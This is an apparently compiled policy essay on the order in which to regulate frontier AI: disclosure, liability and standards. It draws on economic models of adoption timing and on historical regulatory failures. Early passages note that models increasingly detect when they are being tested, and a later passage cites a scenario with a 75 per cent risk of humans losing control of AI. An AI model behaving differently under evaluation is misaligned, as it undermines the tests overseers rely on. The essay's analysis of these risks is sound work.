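# The order of regulatory steps when AI hazards are not yet understood

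## Why the order of regulatory steps matters

Governments are writing safety rules for the most capable AI systems while researchers still do not know which tests predict the harm a system will do. A legislature's three main options are to make companies report what they know about their systems, to make them pay for the damage they cause, and to prescribe the tests and precautions they must carry out. A country may well end up using all three, but which should come first is an open question. The order matters because later steps need information, trained people and political support, which earlier steps may or may not supply.

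The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In an early white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term only for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, drop the condition about danger and use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Under the narrower definition, someone must judge how dangerous a model could be before knowing whether the rules cover it. The 2023 paper's stopgap was to look at models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and lawmakers have often done the same.

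Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Storing petrol in a garage is a hazard; the risk depends on how likely a fire is and how much damage it would do. Researchers can name a number of hazards from frontier models, such as a novice getting help with a biological weapon, but they can rarely put a defensible figure on the risk. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about an AI model.

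Part of the problem is that a model can perform differently in tests before release than it does in the world, a difference Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks. If a law had made release depend on those scores, both versions would have passed. Models have also become more likely to detect that they are being tested, which makes a good result harder to interpret.

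### Three places to start

A disclosure-first sequence begins by requiring companies to hand over or publish their safety plans, test results and incident reports. Allergen rules similarly let a biscuit manufacturer use nuts but require it to list them on the packet.

A liability-first approach starts by making people pay for the damage they cause. For example, a shopkeeper may have to pay compensation if a customer slips on a wet floor and breaks a wrist. Nobody tells the shopkeeper beforehand which mat to buy or how often to mop, and the prospect of paying should be enough motivation to work that out.

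A standards-first approach starts by specifying the precaution, as when a building code sets the height of a stair rail before anyone has fallen. This works well for stairs because builders know how people fall. Anyone writing a standard for frontier models would know much less about how those models could cause harm.

### Acting early and acting late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the classic statement of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) apply this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, to AI in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*.

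*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's argument as a tension between knowledge and control. Many effects of a technology appear only after people have deployed it at scale and arranged their lives around it. By then it is harder to control, because the people who depend on it or profit from it resist new limits. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

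Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and much of his work concerns remedies. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct, keep several technical options open, and actively manage entrenchment. This advice also applies to legislation, because people come to depend on rules as they do on technologies. A legislature that is unsure of its first rule therefore has reason to choose one it can easily undo.

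The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts pollution control among the successes, because even a new kind of factory emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. Nuclear power and civil aviation did well because technically competent operators ran a limited number of facilities or highly standardised designs, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The harder cases involve newly identified causes of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined.

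Frontier AI looks more like the hard cases, though not for every hazard. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is now robust, but the evidence on what future models might do comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A government might therefore be ready to set a standard for one hazard while it can only ask for information about another.

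A second difficulty is that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts do. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem, which is also the subtitle of a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. As a result, some rules stay in force after they no longer fit what they govern, and some new activities have no rules at all. Leading AI models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major statute usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements at a given amount of training computation, are an example of rules that can fall behind. Developers have learned to get better results by using more computation when a model answers a question, and a threshold based only on training does not count this computation.

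The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are easy to confuse, but they need different solutions. If a parliament could legislate overnight, it would solve the pacing problem but still not know what to enact. Perfect foresight would resolve the Collingridge dilemma, but legislation could still lag behind the technology. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the oversight of frontier AI, finds both weaknesses in the mechanisms from other industries that are used as models. Their designers had in mind slower technologies that operated within one country, with risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

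Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's version of this problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench a useless or harmful measure, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This version puts more weight than Collingridge's on the harm a bad early rule can do. The report makes no policy recommendations. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, builds on it and rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions on speculative grounds. Xavier recommends that governments act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, and revise. This is sensible advice about attitude, but a legislature that accepts all of it must still choose which instrument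 to use first.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers and economists sort these instruments by whether they take effect before harm occurs (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). Safety standards are *ex ante* because officials decide in advance what precautions a company must take, and can penalise a breach even if nobody has been hurt. Liability is *ex post* because a court decides who pays after an injury, but it also works partly in advance, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Disclosure is mostly *ex ante*, though incident reports come after something has gone wrong.

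The standard comparison of liability and regulation comes from the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine which is better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these factors do not all favour the same system. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a very large disaster could cost more than any company can pay, and victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, both of which favour rules that apply before harm occurs.

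A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's failings. The model does not settle which to use first, because it concerns the best mixture for a regulator whose knowledge is limited and stays that way. The value of using one instrument first lies largely in what the regulator learns from it.

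Writing on AI governance has so far focused heavily on rules that apply before harm occurs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even a sophisticated catalogue of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that scholars have neglected what happens after harm occurs, including who is responsible and what compensation is fair. The criticism of prediction is fair, but it gives only limited support to starting with liability, because the paper also cites a growing body of legal scholarship that finds existing liability rules inadequate for AI, whether or not they require proof of fault.

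### What one step needs from another

To choose a good test and pass mark, whoever writes a standard needs results from many models and some record of which results preceded real trouble. Developers have most of this information. They know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for registration and reporting requirements partly so that regulators would know what to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the term "evidence-generating policy" for policy designed to produce the evidence that later policy will use. It adds that transparency is most valuable when it is purposeful and somebody can act on it. That condition matters because companies' published safety frameworks, their plans for managing severe risks, currently differ in the risks they cover and in where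 they set their thresholds, and a regulator would struggle to derive a common pass mark from them.

A regulator can set a modest standard before it has the data for a stricter one. The modest standard can require a developer to run certain tests and report the results, without specifying what result is good enough. The regulator can then use those reports to write a stricter rule.

Lawsuits have a similar need. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts judge reasonable care by what a careful developer would have done, based on industry custom, published standards and expert testimony. Where none of these has settled, the two sides' experts may disagree, and a developer cannot tell in advance how much caution is enough to avoid liability. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for how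 courts could trace fault in AI systems, would let developers use documented good practice as evidence of reasonable care. It also calls on legislatures to require the transparency and record-keeping that the analysis depends on.

A legislature can avoid part of this problem with strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. The claimant must still prove what caused the harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that this can be difficult when responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on the model, the business that deployed the application and the person using it.

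*Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity to control a technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A statute provides only the legal authority, and enforcement also depends on the people who carry it out. How much competence an agency needs depends on what the law requires it to do, and one proposed sequence increases those requirements in stages. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, such as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval before starting. A small office can log notifications, but an agency that rejects a leading laboratory's safety argument needs staff who understand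 it about as well as the people who wrote it.

The staff do not have to wait for the statute. *Who Can Say No?* proposes using contracts with developers to build expertise and establish expectations while lawmakers draft it, but stresses that a contract cannot replace the law. The paper also identifies a risk that supervisors will hold a power and never use it, a failure it associates mainly with banking. It therefore proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to act and submit them to review.

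The last dependency is political, because each step creates groups with a stake in what follows. In the environmental cases that *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews, advocates of control often lost the first round or two but did better later, as the harmful activity grew and innovators showed that cleaner methods were feasible and affordable. Early disclosure rules for AI could help in the same way, by putting incidents on the public record and creating work for independent testers, who would then have an interest in stricter testing. Early standards could help or hinder later regulation, because a company that has spent heavily on compliance has reason to want its competitors held to the same rule, but also to oppose replacing that rule with a better one. Any first step may also do harm by persuading voters and legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

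If a legislature responds to these dependencies by waiting for better science, that choice has consequences too. Waiting preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a decision open, but some decisions do not stay open. Once a developer has released a model for public download, nobody can recall it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that AI companies do not bear the harms that are spread thinly across society, so market pressure is unlikely to make up for missing rules. The people who gain from delay also tend to influence how officials interpret the uncertainty. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites work on fisheries where nobody knew how large a catch the stock could bear, and political pressure favoured the optimistic estimates, which led to overfishing.

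## What economic models say about acting early or waiting

Economists have a standard way to value delay when a decision is hard to undo. Suppose a company can build a factory for 100, and the factory will turn out to be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Building today brings an expected profit of 10. If the company can wait to learn the factory's value and build only if it is 180, its expected profit is half of 80, which is 40. The difference of 30 is the option value of waiting. A positive expected profit is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible commitment, because committing also gives up the chance to learn first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can pay the full cost of deploying AI now, wait, or take the middle course of running a pilot.

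Waiting can also allow irreversible harm, which can outweigh the option value. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies this to climate policy, where a planner can cut emissions now or first learn how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be the better choice if the planner learns quickly and the climate changes slowly, but the planner should act early if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

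For AI, "waiting" can mean delaying regulation, which lets companies carry on, or making companies wait, which is itself a form of regulation. Most of the models below are about how fast society should adopt a risky technology, so a result that favors delay supports regulating early.

The models differ mainly in how people learn about the risk. In some, people learn as time passes, however widely they use the technology (learning by waiting). In others, they learn by using it (learning by doing). A hospital that tries an AI triage tool on one ward for three years may discover that nurses slowly lose a skill. If it uses the tool on every ward for a month, it is more likely to discover a rare error.

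### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a "disaster" arrives at some unknown date, when it becomes clear that the technology has many harmful uses. Every sector using it at that point suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. If the technology is safe, no disaster ever comes. Nobody knows at the start whether it is safe, but each year without a disaster makes that more likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn this at the same pace however many sectors use the technology, even if none do.

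In one numerical example, the planner starts with a 20 per cent probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of danger falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

The planner lets a sector adopt the new technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the product of four quantities: the current probability that the technology is dangerous, the rate at which a disaster would then arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the damage it would suffer if it could not. Sectors with little potential for damage adopt first, and others follow as the probability of danger falls. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The example assumes damage of one to five times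 a sector's output and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years, even though the technology is more valuable than it would be with slower growth. Faster growth delays adoption for two reasons. Potential damage grows with capability, so being unable to abandon the technology is more dangerous. Most of the benefit also comes far in the future, so waiting a few years loses relatively little. This result depends on the potential damage being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth brings adoption forward.

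Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax delays adoption but cannot change the order. A regulator can change the order by barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until a set date, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a well-chosen rule of this kind improves on no regulation. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban than to a supervised trial. To write such a rule, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of which sectors could do the most harm.

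The weak point for policy is the assumption that knowledge comes with time alone. In practice, somebody has to run the studies and publish the results. A government that slowed adoption without requiring any reporting might learn little during the delay. The authors accept that early adoption might also help people learn, but leave that case to later work.

### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that a planner can learn about AI's harms only by deploying it. In the first of the model's two periods, the planner chooses how widely to deploy AI. Each unit of deployment brings a benefit and, if the technology is harmful, a larger amount of damage. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share deployed, so a planner who deploys to 30 per cent of the market has a 30 per cent chance of discovering it.

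If the planner can reverse the deployment, it should deploy fully or not at all. An invented example shows how learning affects that choice. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who ignored learning would deploy only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. If the probability is 35 per cent, full deployment has an expected result of 1 − (0.35 × 4) = −0.4 in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the 65 per cent of cases where it is harmless, the planner collects the benefit again, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 and brings the expected total to 0.185. Learning therefore raises the highest acceptable probability of harm from 25 to about 39 per cent.

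Finding out about damage is less useful if the planner cannot reverse the deployment, because the damage continues anyway. The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a planner who cannot learn. An optimistic planner is one who would deploy even without learning. Gans uses "lab learning" to mean the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

| How the planner learns | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
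|---|---|---|
| By doing | Deploy faster | Slower if optimistic; can be faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

Which row applies depends on the hazard. Laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as they do for building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before release. His argument is persuasive for these harms, but it does not apply to a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because the signal of harm could be an attack.

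Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a trial release to a small group, which they call beta testing. In their model, a developer chooses how far to go beyond existing AI, and going further makes the side effects more uncertain. Immediate release is best for both the developer and society when uncertainty is low, and testing first is best for both when it is high. At intermediate levels, the developer would release immediately even though society would be better off with a test first.

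In the main version of the model, even a tiny trial is as informative as a full release, so a developer risks almost nothing by testing. An appendix drops that assumption and finds that if small trials rarely reveal anything, the developer's best choice may be to release to a large group at once or not at all. The case for staged release therefore depends on whether a small trial can reveal the harm. A trial with a thousand users could show that a model gives bad medical advice, but not how it would affect an election if most voters used it.

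The paper then considers how to make developers act as society would want. Charging them for actual harm works if they can pay in full, but if their liability is capped, they ignore any damage above the cap. If they are more optimistic than the regulator, they take too much risk even under full liability. The regulator could instead charge for expected harm and adjust the charge for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

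Under the remaining option, testing and approval, the regulator would ideally refuse any model that went further beyond existing AI than society wanted. But once a company has built such a model, and tests suggest that its benefits exceed its costs, the regulator would rather approve it. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the regulator would like to announce it but will not want to carry it out. Companies can foresee the approval, so they build riskier models than they should. Guerreiro and colleagues still recommend testing and approval, and add that it would take large public investment in computing and expertise.

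### The adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by waiting and learning by doing in one model and look for a policy that a regulator would actually carry out.

In each period, a company chooses the scale of a technology, which can mean how far the technology is developed or how widely it is deployed. The company can raise the scale or hold it steady, but never lower it. The technology is either good, so that society gains from a larger scale, or bad, so that society loses more as the scale grows. The company and the regulator start with the same probability that it is good. Both can learn whether it is good as the scale rises and as time passes, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator. What they learn can depend on scale and time together, since some side effects may appear only after a technology has run at a large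 scale for years.

The company also weighs gains more heavily, relative to losses, than society does. For example, the company might gain 20 when society gains 10, but lose only 4 when society loses 10. Formally, the company's payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff and is zero when society's is zero. This assumption covers a company that ignores part of the harm and one that receives a disproportionately large share of the benefits. It excludes a company that is more cautious than society.

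The regulator may combine taxes, subsidies and bans in any way, as long as they depend only on what it can observe. It does not know what the company will learn privately or how far the company's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge each policy by its worst case, which is the result for society when the company's private learning and preferences are least favourable.

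The resulting policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how it would run the technology itself, using only its own information. It would raise the scale, watch what happened, stop for that period when going further looked too risky, and reconsider in the next. The scale at which it would stop becomes the company's legal maximum for the period. The company can do as it likes below that maximum and pays no tax.

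As an invented example, suppose the cap in the first year is 10. The regulator might raise it to 30 if the year goes well, or leave it at 10 if serious problems appear. The cap never falls, because the company cannot reduce the scale. A company with a cap of 30 might still stop at 15 if it sees something worrying in its own data.

No other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee (Theorem 1). The proof starts with a company that knows only what the regulator knows. No policy can do better with that company than the regulator could by running the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result.

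On average, the speed limit always leaves society at least as well off as direct control would. If the company goes right up to the cap, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops short, it has either received bad news or decided that it is worth waiting for more information. Because this company is keener to scale up than society is, a reason strong enough to hold it back would also be strong enough for society. The policy therefore leaves the company free below the cap, so that society benefits from what the company knows without having to extract that information.

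If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against both unknown learning and unknown preferences (Theorem 2). A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot switch to another policy that would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some.

Other policies can offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, it could combine the same cap with payments that encourage the company to scale up towards it. The regulator would later want to end the payments, because a company with bad news would be more likely to stop without them. This matters because a legislature usually cannot bind its successors, and a company that expects the rules to change may act now to influence the change.

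The model assumes that the regulator wants exactly what society wants, so the theorem covers only one reason for it to change course, which is that doing so would benefit society. The speed limit removes that temptation, but the theorem does not show that a real agency would resist lobbying.

The theorems also give the form of the policy, but not a number. The guarantee is only as good as what the regulator could achieve with its own information, so a badly informed regulator gets a weak guarantee. Better information can strengthen the guarantee but never weaken it, because the regulator can ignore what it does not need. This is a formal reason to require disclosure before a cap, or at least alongside it.

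Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where delay also gives people time to make a bad technology safer, and find that the same kind of cap is still best. They do not claim that governments need one now. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a lot.

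### Limiting both risk and delay

Extra time reduces risk only if it is used well for safety research, and nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), a different economist from Joshua Gans, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. Some current proposals for slowing frontier AI include promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to avoid delaying progress so long that a foreign rival takes the lead.

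Gan models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The model's numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The regulator can allow 12 months of delay, for a total of 30.

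Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were only 57 per cent as productive, it would take the full 30 months and leave no computing power for development. Below that level, no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

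One policy that can keep both is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. The laboratory's computing power quadruples during that year, so the old path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. The paper does not settle whether any policy works between 57 and 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

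With better evidence, a regulator could offer the same guarantee while giving up less service value. If it could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, it could keep both promises by giving up 4.1 per cent of five-year service value. Measuring how well safety research works may therefore pay for itself before the ceiling becomes law.

Slowing down can also increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a rule limiting capability research to a small share of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. A one-year pause at the start would still lower the probability by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would resume with more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. The pause result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous, which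 is open to doubt.

### When the rule is hard to change

None of these models includes a cost to the regulator for changing a rule. Several examine technology that is hard to reverse, but laws can be hard to reverse too. That is the worry about premature codification, which means writing a requirement into law before anyone knows whether it tracks the hazard. A small example with invented numbers can include the cost of changing a rule.

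Suppose a hazard has a 0.2 probability of being serious, in which case it does 100 of harm in each of two periods. A rule costs 10 a period. A rule written before the government learns about the hazard has a 50 per cent chance of fitting, while one written afterwards always fits. If the rule fits, it prevents all the harm; otherwise it prevents none. Disclosure costs 2 and reveals by the second period whether the hazard is serious. Without disclosure, the government cannot find out in time. Revising or removing an entrenched rule costs 15, but a rule that expires costs nothing to drop or replace.

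| Policy | Period one | Period two | Expected total | Total if harm is 1,000 a period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without disclosure | 20 | 20 | 40 | 310 |
| Disclose, then rule | 22 | 2 | 24 | 204 |
| Entrenched rule now, plus disclosure | 22 | 11.5 | 33.5 | 123.5 |
| Expiring rule now, plus disclosure | 22 | 2 | 24 | 114 |

A government that waits without disclosure faces expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20 in the first period. It enters the second period knowing no more, and doing nothing again would add another 20 of expected harm. A rule would cost 10 and, because it misses the hazard half the time, leave 10 of expected harm, which also adds 20. The total over both periods is 40 either way.

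If the government requires disclosure first, disclosure costs 2 and the expected harm in period one is still 20. In period two, the government writes a rule only if the hazard is serious, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The total is 24.

An immediate rule with disclosure costs 10 + 2 in period one and leaves 10 of expected harm, for a total of 22. If the rule is entrenched, there is an 80 per cent chance that the hazard turns out not to be serious and the government keeps a rule it knows to be useless, because removing it would cost 15 and keeping it costs 10 (0.8 × 10 = 8). There is a 10 per cent chance that the hazard is serious and the rule fits (0.1 × 10 = 1), and a 10 per cent chance that the hazard is serious but the rule does not fit, so the government has to pay for both a revision and the rule (0.1 × 25 = 2.5). The expected second-period cost is therefore 11.5, which brings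 the total to 33.5. If the rule expires after period one instead, the government needs one in period two only if the hazard is serious, so the expected second-period cost is 2 (0.2 × 10) and the total is 24.

Most of the difference between the entrenched rule and the expiring one, 8 out of 9.5, comes from keeping a useless rule because it is too expensive to remove.

If harm is 1,000 a period, an immediate rule becomes much better than waiting for information, even if the rule is entrenched and has only a 50 per cent chance of fitting. Waiting without disclosure costs 200 in period one. In period two, a rule written without information now costs less than no rule (10 + 100 = 110, against 200), so the total is 310. Disclosing and then writing a rule costs 2 + 200 + 2 = 204. An immediate rule costs 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 in period one. Its second-period cost is unchanged, at 11.5 if the rule is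 entrenched and 2 if it expires, which brings the totals to 123.5 and 114.

The best order therefore depends on the size of the harm and the cost of revision. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure alone is the better first step when the harm is below 100 per period, and an immediate rule that expires is better when it is above 100. An entrenched rule is better than disclosing first only when the harm exceeds 195.

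Disclosure is part of the best policy at both levels of harm, largely because in this example it costs little and is reliable. If disclosure revealed the truth only some of the time, disclosing first would still be better than waiting when harm is 100, as long as it revealed the truth more than one time in nine. The example also makes the expiring rule look better by assuming that the legislature will drop a rule it no longer needs.

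### What the models take for granted

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, scale is a single number that the regulator can see. For a frontier model, it could mean the computing power used in training, the computing power used to answer questions, or the number of users, and a company that reaches a cap on one can expand another. Gan replies that computing power is practical to regulate, citing research that finds it can be detected, monitored and separated into training and use. He concedes that safety research is harder to separate from capability research, which is a serious problem for any rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety. The difficulty of measurement is a reason to start with reporting, which can show what a regulator is able to measure. It is not a reason to prefer a tax on scale to a cap, because both would need the same measurements.

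The models also assume that developers obey the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo model one company and one regulator, with no foreign competitor and no way for anyone else to copy the technology. In Gan's model, the laboratory obeys, and the rival appears only as a fixed limit on delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo say they aim to show that speed limits are a principled way to control companies that take too much risk. They leave monitoring, enforcement, and the question of who sets the limit to democratic debate. That is reasonable for a theory paper, but it means their theorems cannot establish that a cap should come first. A government that needs several years to build the means of enforcing a cap has to do something else in the meantime.

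The assumption that the regulator has meaningful probabilities is the hardest to defend, because they are rarely available for frontier models. Gan's ceiling, for instance, would require outside assessors to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their model's values but think it reasonable to assume that regulators know something about where harm is likely. They note that the European Union's AI Act already sorts uses of AI by risk.

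The papers on speed limits and risk ceilings each relax part of this assumption. The speed limit's guarantee holds however the company learns, although the regulator still needs a starting probability and a view of how its own evidence bears on that probability. Gan's regulator can work with only a lower bound on the productivity of safety research, but the model assumes that it already knows how dangerous each level of capability would be without that research. He also reran his scenario with catastrophe risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent instead of 75. The productivity needed to keep both promises did not change, but he had lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which makes the result less reassuring.

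A better defence is that a decision often depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold. In the invented example with harm of 1,000 a period, an immediate rule that expires is better than starting with disclosure whenever the hazard has more than a 2 per cent chance of being serious. For an entrenched rule, the threshold is about 4 per cent. A legislature unsure whether the probability is 5 or 50 per cent would make the same choice either way. This defence fails when the probability might be far below 1 per cent and the harm might be enormous, because the right choice then depends on two numbers nobody can estimate.

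## What goes wrong when rules are fixed too early, and how often

An early safety rule is a bad choice if it will probably miss the hazard and would be hard to remove. The invented example in the last section assumed figures for both. Real cases show how early rules go wrong, but provide much less evidence of how often they do.

### Four ways to fail

A regulator often cannot measure a hazard directly, so it measures a proxy, something related that is easier to check. A fisheries agency that wants to limit the catch might limit the length of boats. Owners then build wider boats with stronger engines, and the catch grows although every boat complies. A proxy can also become a less accurate measure of the hazard without anyone trying to get around the rule. Better nets, for example, would increase the catch from boats of the same length.

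A rule can also lock companies into one technical method. If a better method comes along, they must keep using the old one or pay for both. If the required method is not ready, they must install something that does not work.

Companies that have paid to comply may defend the rule. Suppose a safety test requires a laboratory that costs 20 million, and somebody invents a better test that needs no laboratory. A company that already owns a laboratory has little to gain from the new test, which would let smaller rivals into the market.

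Finally, a failed rule can make the next one harder to pass. Opponents can cite the failure against any proposed replacement, and an agency that has lost in court may not try again even after the technology has improved.

### Digital signatures in Utah

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 was the first law of its kind. Businesses wanted to make contracts over the internet, but it was unclear whether courts would accept a signature without ink. Cryptographers had a solution in which the signer uses a secret number, the private key, to produce a code that depends on the document. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

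The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is. Utah's Act provided for licensed companies, called certification authorities, to check people's identities and issue certificates linking each person to a key. It gave a signature made this way the same legal force as one on paper.

It also settled who would pay for losses. A certification authority could limit its liability by stating a maximum amount in the certificate, while a person who failed to take reasonable care of a private key could be liable for the resulting losses. The lawyer Bradford Biddle pointed out in 1996 that this was a poor deal for consumers. Federal law limited a cardholder's loss from a stolen credit card to $50, but a stolen key could cost its owner far more.

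Few people used the system. Online shops found that they could take a card number over an encrypted connection and that a click on "I agree" was good enough for most contracts. In 2000, Utah adopted a uniform state law that recognised electronic signatures regardless of the technology used, and Congress passed a similar federal law. Utah repealed the 1995 Act in 2006.

The technology the legislature chose, certificates and public keys, now protects most web traffic. But it mainly identifies websites to people, and the Act was meant to identify people to each other. Legislators had fixed the method before they knew what customers would use it for.

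The mistake did little damage because the Act was optional. Anyone who disliked the licensed system could ignore it, and few companies had invested enough in it to oppose its repeal. Washington and Minnesota did pass similar laws before anyone had tested the idea. But the failure did not put legislators off electronic signatures, since they had passed the broader laws six years before the repeal.

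### Antilock brakes on trucks

The air-brake case is more serious, because the rule was compulsory and may have made trucks more dangerous. When a truck's wheels lock during hard braking, the driver can no longer steer, and the trailer may swing into other lanes. In 1971, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standard 121 to prevent this. After several postponements, it applied the standard to new trailers and trucks in early 1975.

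Standard 121 required a truck travelling at 60 miles an hour to stop within a set distance, stay in its lane and not lock its wheels. It did not specify a technology, but manufacturers could pass only by fitting electronic antilock systems, which were new to heavy trucks. A standard that specifies only a result can therefore still commit manufacturers to one method, if no other method can achieve that result.

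The truck maker Paccar and several trade associations sued. In *Paccar v. NHTSA* (1978), a federal appeals court found that the antilock systems had failed so often on the road that trucks with them might be more hazardous than trucks without them. The court suspended the requirements that had made the systems necessary and left the rest of the standard in force. The agency would need better evidence that antilock brakes were reliable in everyday use before requiring them again.

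NHTSA eventually collected that evidence. Manufacturers had developed more dependable antilock systems in the 1980s, and the agency followed 200 tractors with them through two years of ordinary work. In 1995 it required antilock brakes on new heavy vehicles, starting with tractors built from March 1997. NHTSA later estimated that antilock brakes on tractors had reduced police-reported crashes by about 3 per cent.

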